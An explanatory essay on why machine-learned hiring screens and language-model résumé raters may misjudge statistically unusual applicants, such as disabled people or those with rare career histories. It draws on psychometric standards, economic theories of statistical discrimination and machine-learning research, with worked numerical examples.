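# How learned screening models judge statistically unusual people, by the standards of psychometrics

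## Who counts as statistically unusual, and what is a fair score?

A screening model is a computer model, learned from data, whose score determines or helps determine which job applicants go forward. Employers use these models to sort more applications than their recruiters could read. Psychologists have been building tests for employers for over a century, much longer than such software has existed, and they have developed methods for checking whether a score can be trusted. These methods are part of psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities, traits and knowledge.

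Most of those methods describe how well a test works across many people, and are less useful for checking how well it works for an applicant who resembles few of the others. A model may rank most applicants well and still misjudge someone with an unusual career or an unusual way of answering questions, and an employer who rejects that person will never see how they would have done in the job.

### One applicant and one score

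Imagine a woman who applies to coordinate deliveries at a logistics firm. She has six years of relevant experience, a gap of three years when she was ill, and a result slightly above average on the firm's online questionnaire. Software extracts these facts from her application and turns them into numbers, the model's inputs. A very simple model, with invented weights, might combine them like this:

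z = −1.0 + 0.25 × (years of experience) − 0.5 × (years of gap) + 0.8 × (questionnaire result)

Her questionnaire result is 0.2 standard deviations above the average, which brings her total to −0.84. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1, in her case 0.30. The firm reads this as a 30% chance that she would earn a good rating from her supervisor after a year. That rating is the criterion, the outcome that the score is meant to predict. Because 0.30 is below the firm's cut-off of 0.50, the software marks her "not recommended", and a recruiter with four hundred applications may never open hers.

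Without her three-year gap, she would have scored 0.66 instead of 0.30 and passed. Suppose nobody in the firm's records had a gap of more than a few months. Within that range, longer gaps went with somewhat lower ratings, and the formula extends the same slope to three years. Her input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training data, which therefore provide little or no evidence for her score. Yet her 0.30 looks the same as the 0.30 of an applicant with a hundred close matches in the records.

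This firm trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, on its own staff. Another firm might instead give the résumé and job description to a general language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with an instruction to rate the match out of 100. The first firm can check how unusual an applicant with long gaps is by counting similar people in its staff file. The second firm usually can't inspect the enormous body of text its language model was trained on, so it can't tell how unusual an applicant is compared with that text. A career that is rare at the firm may be common in the text, or the reverse. The rating also has no established relation to any outcome at the firm until someone compares such ratings with how people did in the job.

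### Four kinds of unusual person

A Deaf applicant whose first language is a sign language belongs to a small group, though her schooling, experience and test answers may all be ordinary. If the staff file includes only two people from her group, or none, the firm cannot check whether its scores work for that group as they do for everyone else.

Other people are unusual only in their combination of features. An example is a former nurse who retrained as a programmer at fifty and has mostly worked part-time. Each of these facts is common enough. If three independent features each occur in one person in ten, one person in a thousand has all three, and a staff file of 2,000 would hold about two such people. Comparing men with women, or older with younger applicants, would miss them.

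A person can also have an unremarkable history but give an odd pattern of answers. On a reasoning test of 40 questions, an applicant might miss many of the easy ones and get most of the hard ones right. Her total of 24 may be average, and the employer receives only the total. She may have panicked at the start, her screen reader may have garbled the first page, or she may have bought the answers to the hard questions.

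An applicant who answers 39 of the 40 questions correctly and misses only the hardest has an extreme score but an ordinary pattern of answers, one the test makers had in mind when they included hard questions. The test may measure less precisely at the top, where few questions separate one very able person from another, but there is no special reason to doubt what his score means. A very high or low score therefore does not by itself make someone an "unusual applicant", or "outlier". Those terms are best kept for people whose data lie far from most of the data the model learned from.

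Disability often makes a person statistically unusual in three ways at once, through membership of a small group, a rare combination of traits and an unusual pattern of answers. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard, uses a legal definition of disability that includes physical, sensory, cognitive and learning impairments, among others, whether permanent, temporary or episodic, and whether visible or not. Many people fit that definition, but they belong to many small groups with little in common. Illness and treatment also lead to career gaps, part-time years and late qualifications, in combinations that differ from person to person. The standard gives the diversity of disabled people "in systems designed to favour statistical averages" as the reason it is urgent.

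The odd answer patterns have a different origin. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, separate the skills that a test targets from the "access skills" a person needs in order to show them. They write about education, but the distinction applies fairly well to hiring. A dyslexic applicant may be able to do every calculation in a numerical test and lose marks only on questions set in long paragraphs. Rodriguez and Thurlow attribute the difficulty less to the person than to interactions between the test and the person that the designers did not intend. Whether someone is an outlier similarly depends on the setting, so the woman with the three-year gap would be an ordinary applicant to a firm that had hired many people back after long illness.

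### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the same people go through the same procedure again. Psychometricians often express it as a standard error of measurement, which is roughly how much one person's score would vary over repeated testing:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the reliability is 0.84, the standard error is 4. An applicant who scores 48 against a cut-off of 50 could easily have passed on another day. But 4 is an average over a population. The error may be twice as large for some people, and the published figure would not show it.

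Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. No test is valid in itself, since an arithmetic test may be good evidence of bookkeeping skill but useless for judging patience with customers. In hiring, the usual evidence of validity is a correlation between scores and a criterion, such as supervisors' ratings. The criterion is also a measurement and has its own faults. If supervisors mark down people who work from home, a model that accurately predicts those ratings will mark them down too.

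Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual outcomes among people with the same score. If 1,000 people score 0.30 and 300 of them go on to do well, the model is perfectly calibrated at that score. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 had long gaps for illness, and 14 of those 20 did well. Of the other 980, 286 (29%) did well. The overall rate is still 30%, but the model underestimated the success rate of the 20 people with gaps by 40 percentage points.

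### Four ways to misjudge a person

That last case is an example of predicting too low. The error is systematic, meaning that it runs in the same direction for people of the same sort, so an employer with enough such cases could measure and correct it. Predicting too high is also a misjudgement, and it harms the employer or the person who lands in a job they cannot do.

A model's scores for unusual people can also be right on average but noisier than its scores for ordinary people. Suppose a group of applicants all have a true 60% chance of doing well. The model might score the ordinary ones between 0.55 and 0.65 and the unusual ones between 0.35 and 0.85. Both sets average 0.60, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference. With a cut-off of 0.50, all the ordinary applicants pass and some of the unusual ones fail. No fixed correction would help them, because nobody knows in advance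 whose score is too low and whose is too high.

Psychometricians call the quality a test is supposed to measure its construct, and they call variation in scores caused by something else construct-irrelevant variance. An employment test with harder vocabulary than the job needs, for example, is partly a test of English. The vocabulary may make no difference to native speakers but decide the result for a recent immigrant. Retesting will not expose the fault, because the applicant will stumble over the same words and the score will look reliable.

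The remaining fault is overconfidence. For the woman with the three-year gap, 0.30 might be a reasonable best guess, but the firm's records would fit 0.10 or 0.70 equally well. For an applicant who closely resembles a hundred others in those records, the range might be 0.25 to 0.35. If the software reports only 0.30 for both, the recruiter has no cue to read the woman's application. This can harm her even if the guess is good, because the records don't justify that much confidence in it.

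The faults often occur together. For example, a test that partly measures reading speed will tend to underestimate how well dyslexic applicants would do in jobs with little reading. Distinguishing the faults is still useful because a check designed to find one can miss the others.

### What the testing profession requires

Test makers in the United States work under two main sets of professional rules, neither of which is law. The broader set is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and a society of measurement specialists, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The other set, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, covers hiring and promotion and comes from the Society for Industrial and Organizational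 Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study work.

The current edition of the *Standards* dates from 2014. NCME's *Testing Standards* lists accessibility for all examinees, the role of tests in the workplace and the growing role of technology among the topics that received most attention in that revision. According to the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025), the 1999 edition treated fairness mainly as a question of values and public policy, largely outside the test developer's job. The 2014 edition treats it as a foundation, alongside validity and reliability, and holds developers responsible for it.

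The definition of a fair score is less settled. The *Standards*, as quoted in Smarter Balanced's *Test Fairness*, a report on American school tests, states that the term fairness "has no single technical meaning". The 2014 text describes four views of it: equitable treatment during testing, absence of measurement bias, access to what the test measures, and valid interpretation of individual scores. Its wording still focuses on individuals. The central idea is to remove irrelevant barriers "for any examinee", and a fair test gives scores with "the same meaning for all individuals in the intended population" (quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow). By that standard, a fair score can still be low. A 0.30 for the woman with the gap would be fair if it reflected qualities that the job needs and was as good a guide to her prospects as a 0.30 is for anyone else.

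The evidence that test makers normally collect is much less individual. The *Standards* advise them to estimate precision separately for relevant subgroups when samples are large enough, which rules out a group of two. The *Standards* also call for higher precision when a decision is hard to reverse, such as rejection by a professional school. An automatic rejection that no recruiter reviews seems to be such a decision. The profession makes a promise to every test taker but can mostly show that it keeps that promise only for sizeable groups, so outliers usually lack this evidence.

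Industrial psychologists have been applying these rules to AI for several years. In *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021) doubted whether many of the new tools were based on any job analysis and whether their scores were stable. They urged colleagues to extend the existing standards to these tools. SIOP (2022) then stated that the *Principles* apply to all selection procedures, including those that use machine learning, and set five minimum criteria for AI-based assessments. Scores should be fair and unbiased, accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome, and be consistent on reassessment. Content and scoring should be clearly related to the job, and developers should document every step so that others can audit it.

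In January 2023 SIOP followed this with longer recommendations on validating and using AI-based assessments. Their main theme is that these tools need the same scrutiny as traditional employment tests, though they may meet the standards in different ways. They add a section on day-to-day operation. A vendor could satisfy the criteria on accuracy and consistency with a model that misjudges one applicant in a thousand, because so few cases barely change a correlation. That applicant's protection depends on the word "fair", which the short 2022 statement does not define.

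The *Standards* are being revised. The three sponsoring bodies announced a revision committee in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and at a 2026 session AERA and NCME invited comments on major changes to the chapters on applications, including workplace testing. SIOP's AI guidance relies on the fifth edition of the *Principles* (2018).

### Two meanings of "statistical discrimination"

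Economists use "statistical discrimination" to mean judging a person by the averages of a group. An employer does this when he rejects an applicant because he believes people from her suburb quit sooner. The applicant may be entirely typical of the people in the employer's records.

Accessibility Standards Canada defines the same phrase as the negative impact of statistical reasoning on people who are "outliers or far from the statistical average" in the data. That describes the woman with the three-year gap, whom no group average covers. The organization also calls statistical reasoning inaccurate or wrong for people who are not statistically average, which is too sweeping. The applicant with 39 correct answers out of 40 is far from average, but his score may still describe him well. Evidence is needed to show whether models do worse on outliers, and on which ones.

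The Canadian definition also includes the claim that proportional representation in the data cannot fix the problem, and arithmetic supports this. If one person in a thousand has a certain combination of features, a perfectly proportional file of 2,000 staff contains two of them, which is too few to learn from. An employer could collect extra records for a small group it knows about, but not for a combination nobody has thought to list.

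## Why would a model err more on unusual people?

A learned model contains adjustable numbers, such as the weights in the logistics firm's formula. Training searches for the values that give the smallest average error on past cases, with each case counting equally. Suppose two people in a staff file of 2,000 share a rare combination of features, and a change in the weights would correct an error of one standard deviation (SD) of performance for each of them. Errors are usually squared, so this would lower the total by 2. But if the change also added slightly more than 0.001 to the squared error of each of the other 1,998 people, the total would rise, and training would not keep the change.

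### When it pays to memorise a rare case

A flexible model can avoid this trade-off by fitting the two people separately, in effect memorising them, without changing its predictions for everyone else. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) worked out when this is worthwhile. He defined a case as memorised if the model gives the right answer after training on that case but probably would not have otherwise.

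Suppose the training data contains only one employee of a particular kind. The record of her performance will improve predictions for similar applicants if they make up one in 2,000 of future applicants, but will be almost useless if they make up only one in a million. A single example doesn't show which is true, so a learning algorithm achieves the lowest average error by memorising every such case, which also benefits true outliers as a side effect. Feldman calculated the effect of not memorising for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, a few of them common and most very rare. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the best possible. Complexity penalties, model compression and privacy safeguards all limit memorising, and the resulting loss of accuracy can be greatest for rare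 subgroups.

Feldman had image and text data in mind, where most labels are correct. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, lists a low rate of noise among the theory's assumptions and says it is unclear how far the results apply to more typical datasets. Hiring data seem to fit that assumption poorly, because one supervisor's rating of one employee depends partly on the supervisor and on how that year went. A model that memorised the rating would let that luck affect its score for the next similar applicant.

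Memorising may still help with unusual combinations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that a linear model that has memorised several rare features separately can predict correctly for a combination of them that was absent from its training data. In experiments with neural networks on simple data, this ability depended on the network's design. Memorising should help with the nurse who became a programmer at fifty if the effects of her features add up. If nursing experience matters more in a late career change than in an early one, adding up the separate effects will give the wrong answer.

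### Distance from the data

For ordinary linear regression, statisticians can calculate how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose the logistics firm predicts ratings from the length of people's career gaps alone. For an applicant with a gap of x years,

variance of the prediction = σ² × h, where h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here σ² is the variance of actual ratings around the line, n is the number of staff, x̄ is their average gap, and the sum runs over everyone in the file. Statisticians call h the leverage. With several inputs, h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x, where x lists the applicant's inputs and each row of X lists one staff member's inputs, with a 1 added to each list for the intercept. The leverage then also grows when each input is ordinary but the combination is unusual.

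In a hypothetical sample of 2,000 staff whose gaps average 0.1 years, with an SD of 0.15 years, h is 0.0005 for an applicant with an average gap. For the woman with the three-year gap, it is 0.0005 + 2.9²/45, or about 0.19. The standard error of the prediction is σ times the square root of h, so it rises about twentyfold, from 0.02σ to 0.43σ.

If ratings fall in a straight line as gaps lengthen, the model's prediction for this woman is more uncertain but not biased, because its errors for her would average out to zero if the firm retrained it many times on fresh samples of staff. Accessibility Standards Canada's claim that statistical reasoning is wrong for people far from the average therefore fails in this case, at least if it means that the errors consistently go in one direction. But the firm trains its model only once, so this averaging doesn't help her, and everyone who applies with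 a long gap gets the same error until the firm trains a new one.

Bias appears when the model has the wrong form. Suppose the harm done by a gap levels off after one year, so that a three-year gap is no worse than a one-year gap. The woman's total, z, should then be 0.16 rather than −0.84, and her score should be 0.54, above the firm's cut-off, rather than 0.30. The leverage formula does not detect this error because it assumes the relationship is a straight line. If long gaps instead do more harm per year than short ones, the straight line makes her score too high.

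Models that output probabilities can also be overconfident about unusual people, even when the model's form is right. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) studies logistic regression, the method behind the firm's formula, in an idealised setting with normally distributed inputs, weak true effects and many inputs relative to the number of cases. It proves that the fitted model is overconfident in this setting, and more so when an input is further from the centre of the data or the training sample is small. The model's scores are too extreme, so fewer than 80% of people who score 0.80 succeed and, by symmetry, more than 20% of those who score 0.20 do. Unusual applicants with low scores would then do better on average than their scores imply, and those with high scores would do worse.

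### Penalties on complexity

Designers often add a penalty for large weights to stop a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression, a standard method, minimises half the total squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight then has to reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and a feature that few people have cannot reduce the total error by much.

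Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, give formulas for features that are either present or absent. When such a feature is unrelated to the others and enters the model as 0 or 1,

average estimated effect = true effect × nq(1 − q) / (nq(1 − q) + λ)

where q is the share of people who have the feature. Suppose a firm has 5,000 training cases, sets λ at 50, and uses a qualification that is truly worth +0.5 SD of performance. If half the staff have it, the estimated effect is 0.48, and the model underpredicts their performance by only about 0.01 SD. (The other half of the error falls on staff without the qualification, whom the model slightly overpredicts.) If 1% have it, the estimate drops to 0.25, and the model underpredicts those 50 people by about 0.25 SD.

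If the feature instead goes with performance 0.5 SD worse, the model overpredicts the same 50 people by 0.25 SD, and some of them get jobs they would not have gotten with a more accurate model. Shrinkage moves predictions toward the average, so it harms unusual people whose rare features are strengths and helps those whose rare features are weaknesses.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation (SD) before training removes the dependence on rarity but makes the estimates for rare features noisier. The figures below come from applying Larsson and Wallin's formulas to the same example, assuming the rest of the variation in performance has an SD of 1.

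| Staff with the qualification | Average estimate, 0/1 feature | Standard error | Average estimate, standardised feature | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (50%) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 50 (1%) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 (0.1%) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Standardising is clearly better with 50 people. With five, the firm can choose between an estimate that is reliably far too small and one that is right on average but could easily come out at 0 or 1.

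The penalty can distort the effects of rare combinations even more. Larsson and Wallin also tested the lasso, a related method that sets weak effects to exactly zero. When they added a term combining a yes-or-no feature with another feature and standardised it in the usual way, the lasso generally shrank the term's effect too much unless about half the cases had the yes-or-no feature. Models built from decision trees have a similar penalty. If a designer requires at least 20 people in each final group, the model cannot treat two people as a group of their own.

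### The economists' model of statistical discrimination

A penalty is not the only reason to pull predictions toward an average. An employer who knows that a test is noisy should do it too, and economists have built a theory of discrimination on this. Edmund Phelps proposed it in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated it. Each worker has a true ability, and the employer sees only a score, which equals ability plus random error. The best prediction is

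predicted ability = (1 − r) × group mean + r × score

where r is the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that reflects real differences in ability.

Suppose two groups have the same mean ability, 0, and the same spread of ability, but a test has a reliability of 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. One applicant from each group scores +2, measured in SDs of true ability. The first applicant's predicted ability is +1.6, and the second's is only +0.8. An employer who requires a predicted ability above +1 hires the first applicant and rejects the second, although they have equal scores and come from equally able groups.

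A noisy test helps low scorers, because a score of −2 becomes a prediction of −1.6 in the well-measured group and −0.8 in the poorly measured group. Aigner and Cain pointed out that if employers hire everyone and pay them their predicted ability, both groups earn the same on average, and they declined to call this economic discrimination. The groups fare differently if employers hire only people whose predictions are above a cut-off. About 16% of each group has a true ability above +1, but a cut-off of +1 admits about 13% of the well-measured group and 6% of the poorly measured group. If the employer needs so many workers that the cut-off falls to −1, the figures become 87% and 94%, which favors the poorly measured group. Poor measurement therefore does most harm where jobs are scarce. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a 1996 model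 by Cornell and Welch in which the better-measured group becomes almost certain to fill every position as the number of candidates per job rises.

These predictions are calibrated within each group, but they still underestimate the most able people in both. For people whose true ability is +2, the predictions average +1.6 in the better-measured group and +0.8 in the poorly measured one.

A screening model behaves like this employer only if it has learned that scores are less reliable for some people. A model that fits one line to everyone gets its slope mostly from the larger group and predicts about +1.6 for both applicants. The applicant with the noisy score then passes, with a prediction that is 0.8 too high on average. For someone in her group who scores −2, the prediction is 0.8 too low. If her score is noisy because a screen reader garbled the test, the firm may not know that she belongs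 to a group with less reliable scores.

A test can also pass the same share of two groups while making more errors in one of them. *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Borjas and Goldberg, 1978) gives an example with two groups of four applicants, each with two qualified people. In the first group, the test passes only the two qualified people. In the second, it passes one qualified and one unqualified person, which is no better than chance. Half of each group passes, but the test rejects half of the qualified people in the second group.

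### What models do beyond their data

Different kinds of model can give the same unusual applicant very different scores. The firm's linear formula gave the woman with the three-year gap 0.30. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts each person's outcome as the average for their final group. If the longest gap on file is four months, the tree puts her with the people who had gaps of about that length. If the firm's formula treated her gap as about four months, it would give her 0.62, and she would pass. Nothing in the records shows which score is more accurate.

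Trees predict averages of past outcomes, so they cannot predict an outcome higher than any in the training data. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tables of numbers generated by exact mathematical rules, holding out the rows with the highest answers. On the tables made from school-level problems, four tree-based methods got at most 0.2% of those answers right. The limit matters less in hiring, where a supervisor's rating usually has a fixed maximum.

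Neural networks are harder to predict. Many use ReLU units, which output zero when the total of their weighted inputs is negative and the total itself when it is positive, so the network builds its curves out of straight pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the range of the training data, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear in any given direction. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that networks with a smoother unit, GELU, also diverge in both directions, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. When a network turns its final total into a probability, distance from the training data can be enough to push the result close to 0 or 1.

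Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that deep networks' predictions often drift toward a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is close to the best guess the network could make without any input. The woman with the gap would then get a score near the firm's overall success rate. The paper's proof covers simple networks, and the drift doesn't always occur, so a firm would have to test its own network to learn which behaviour it has.

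In newer models for tabular data, this behavior can change from one version to the next. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports that version 2 keeps its predictions within or close to the range of outcomes in the data it is given. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, version 2.5 followed the trend beyond that range fairly well but got only 7.8% of the answers exactly right. Raising the number of rows from 128 to 2,048 improved its accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on ordinary rows and by 0.4 points on rows beyond the range. Adding records of typical applicants may likewise do little to improve predictions for unusual ones.

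Sparse data also cause errors within the range of the training data. Rocha and colleagues explain that when a network draws a straight line between two training examples but the true relation is curved, the largest error grows with the square of the distance between the examples. If examples are ten times further apart in one region, the error there can be a hundred times larger.

### What "rare" means for a language model

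For a general language model rating résumés, an unusual résumé is one whose facts or wording are rare in the text the model learned from. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark in three languages, sorts people, places and companies by how many facts a database holds about them. Language models were worse at predicting text about the obscure ones, as measured by perplexity.

Models also have less information about unusual people. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote biographies in an experiment in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a study of copyright protection, a smaller share of its statements was correct for rarely mentioned people. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed such failures in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They concluded that the failures persist for rare, specialised and cultural knowledge even as larger models improve on average, and that common evaluation methods hide them.

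A résumé can easily contain facts of this kind, such as a small foreign college or a trade certificate from a country with little text online. The model may not have learned that the college is highly selective. But an unusual career can also be described in ordinary words. "Nurse", "programmer" and "part-time" are all common, so the text would have low perplexity even if hardly anyone has that history.

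### Experiments on rare inputs

To check whether predictions are worse for rare inputs, researchers need the true answer for every case. Employers see outcomes only for the people they hire, so the best experiments use images and text instead of hiring data.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how atypical each test input was, mostly by its distance from the training data in the network's internal representation, and divided the inputs into equal-sized groups. For image classifiers, a text classifier and Alpaca 7B (an early open language model), accuracy fell and calibration worsened as the inputs became less typical. Even among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were more often wrong.

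The equal group sizes matter because chance alone can make a small group look badly calibrated. Auditors often measure calibration by the absolute gap between predicted and actual success rates, which is never negative, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If a model correctly gives everyone in a group of 20 a 30% chance of success, the measured gap will still average about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for a group of 2,000. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) warns that this effect can substantially inflate the apparent error for small ethnic groups.

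In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers on broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. For example, a network that learned "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes might have to classify a ship. Across four groups of datasets and five network designs, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 percentage points, while average confidence fell by only 2 to 16. One network's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, but its confidence fell only from 93% to 82%.

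When Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images until accuracy fell as much as it had on the unseen subtypes, confidence dropped by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for the subtypes. If screening models behave similarly, a garbled résumé would lower their confidence more than a tidy one from a person with an unfamiliar history. Coverage also made a difference, as accuracy fell least on a wildlife dataset where the networks had trained on 3,427 species from 25 broad orders.

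A model can also be underconfident. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve language models on four benchmarks. In many cases a model was overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others, and the errors partly cancelled in the overall figures. In other cases the errors were mostly in one direction. Their method finds these kinds of input without groups being chosen in advance, but it averages over similar inputs, so it becomes unreliable for an input with few others like it.

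A cut-off can turn modest faults in scores into many wrong decisions. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect 15 kinds of finding in chest X-rays. It ranked cases acceptably overall, but at the chosen cut-offs it missed about two-thirds of the rare findings. That figure is imprecise because the test set held only 56 rare findings. On a much larger dataset, where the model ranked cases poorly, it missed 86% of rare findings.

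## Does validity shown for most applicants hold for unusual ones?

An employer who buys a test or a screening model often relies on evidence from other workplaces, usually a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between scores and the criterion. If the coefficient is 0.30, people who score one SD above the mean perform, on average, 0.30 SD above the mean.

Psychologists long believed that a test's validity depends on the situation, because the same test seemed to predict performance at one firm but not at another, even for the same job. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation was due to chance. They developed validity generalisation, a method for finding out whether a test predicts job performance "regardless of situation or setting" (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011).

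### Eight firms and one test

Suppose eight firms each give a test to 80 employees and compare the scores with supervisors' ratings. The correlations are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. Five are statistically significant and three are not, so the test appears to work at only some firms.

The average correlation, r̄, is 0.25, and the variance of the eight correlations is 0.0131. (With samples of different sizes, larger ones would count for more.) Even if the true correlation were the same everywhere, small samples would produce some variance:

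variance due to sampling error = (1 − r̄²)² / (n − 1)

With n = 80 this is 0.0111, or 85% of the observed variance. Subtracting it leaves 0.0020, an SD of 0.045, so the firms differ much less than their results suggest.

Two corrections follow. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which lowers any correlation with them, so the analyst divides the average by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If that is 0.60, 0.25 becomes 0.32. The second correction is for range restriction, the distortion that arises because firms have outcomes only for people they hired, whose scores usually vary less than applicants' scores do. If U is the SD of scores among applicants divided by the SD among the people studied,

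corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

With U = 1.1, 0.32 becomes 0.35. The remaining SD grows in roughly the same proportion as the average did, from 0.045 to about 0.06. If true validities follow a normal distribution, 80% of them lie within 1.28 SDs of the average, here between 0.27 and 0.43. A ninth firm could then adopt the test with some confidence without running its own study.

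The firm's own study might even mislead it. Schmidt and colleagues (1993) pointed out that sampling error makes it impossible to measure validity accurately in one small local sample. In this example, a firm with 80 employees and a true correlation of 0.25 could easily observe a correlation anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award*, a tribute to Schmidt, findings of this kind led the field to abandon the belief that validity is specific to each situation.

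### Were the corrections too large?

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of the pooled evidence became the standard reference for which selection methods work. Its figures depended heavily on U. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had been using values of U that were too high.

To calculate U, a researcher needs the spread of scores among applicants. Studies that test applicants and follow them up can supply it. But about 80% of the pooled studies are concurrent, meaning that researchers tested current employees hired by some other method. Analysts calculated U from the applicant studies and applied it to the concurrent ones as well.

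The difference can be large. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the SD of scores among those hired is 0.60 of the SD among all applicants, and U is 1.67. If it hires on an interview that correlates 0.50 with the test, the SD is at least 0.90 of the applicant SD, and U is at most about 1.1, unless the firm hires a tenth of applicants or fewer. In the eight-firm example, a U of 1.67 would have given a validity of 0.49 instead of 0.35 from the same data.

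Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they saw no sound basis for estimating U. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with the 1998 figures. In about one setting in ten, true validity is lower than the value in the last column of the table below.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
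|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for all) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questions, weighted by past outcomes | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
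| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Some of the changes come from newer data rather than from the corrections. The estimated validity of cognitive ability has since dropped further. Sackett and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Griebe and others of 113 studies from this century, which found an average validity of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after. The older studies came mostly from manufacturing, and ability may matter less in jobs where supervisors also rate teamwork.

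Oh, Le and Roth criticized the revision, describing conditions under which range restriction does matter in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues replied that the new test would have to correlate above 0.70 with the original hiring method, and the firm would have to have hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They added that few studies meet both conditions. They also said they did not oppose the correction in general, and in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* they endorse it wherever the necessary information exists.

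Ones and Viswesvaran objected that cognitive tests show similar uncorrected validity in both kinds of study, which would suggest that range restriction is similar too. Sackett and colleagues questioned that inference in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, partly because researchers label the two designs loosely.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) raise a more awkward criticism in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. If an analyst corrects some methods for range restriction and not others, a difference between two rows of the table may reflect the correction rather than the methods. They also object to ranking interviews against cognitive ability, because interviews are a way of measuring and cognitive ability is a thing measured. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered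 estimation*, answered that most of these complaints have nothing to do with conservative estimation, which was only their rule for cases where U is unknown. The case against applying one large correction to every study seems strong, but the exact order of the methods is less certain.

### Jobs and settings, not kinds of people

Both sides of this dispute estimate average validity across everyone tested. Each study contributes one correlation for its whole sample, so the variation that remains after the corrections is between workplaces. The calculation does not measure whether validity differs between people within a workplace.

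Suppose a score has a validity of 0.30 for 97% of applicants and zero for the other 3%, and that both groups have the same means and variances on the score and on performance. The overall validity is then

0.97 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.291

In a study of 400 people, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.046, five times the difference between 0.291 and 0.30. A study would need about 41,000 people for that difference to equal two standard errors, and the researcher would still have to know to expect 0.30. Even if the score ranked the 3% backwards, with a validity of −0.30, the overall validity would be 0.282.

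Pooling more studies doesn't help. If unusual people make up 3% of applicants at every firm, true validity is 0.291 at each one, so the analyst finds no variation between firms and concludes that validity generalises perfectly. If their share ranges evenly from 0% to 6% across firms, the SD of true validities is about 0.005, far below any in the table.

A researcher who knows which people to look at can measure validity for them separately, but 400 employees are too few. Only 12 of them belong to the 3%, and a correlation based on 12 people has a standard error of about 0.30. Schmidt's argument against small local studies applies even more strongly here. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a validity of 0.30 from zero, the researcher needs about 85 people from the group, which requires about 2,800 employees. This approach can't be used for the nurse who became a programmer at fifty, because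 there is no group of similar people to study.

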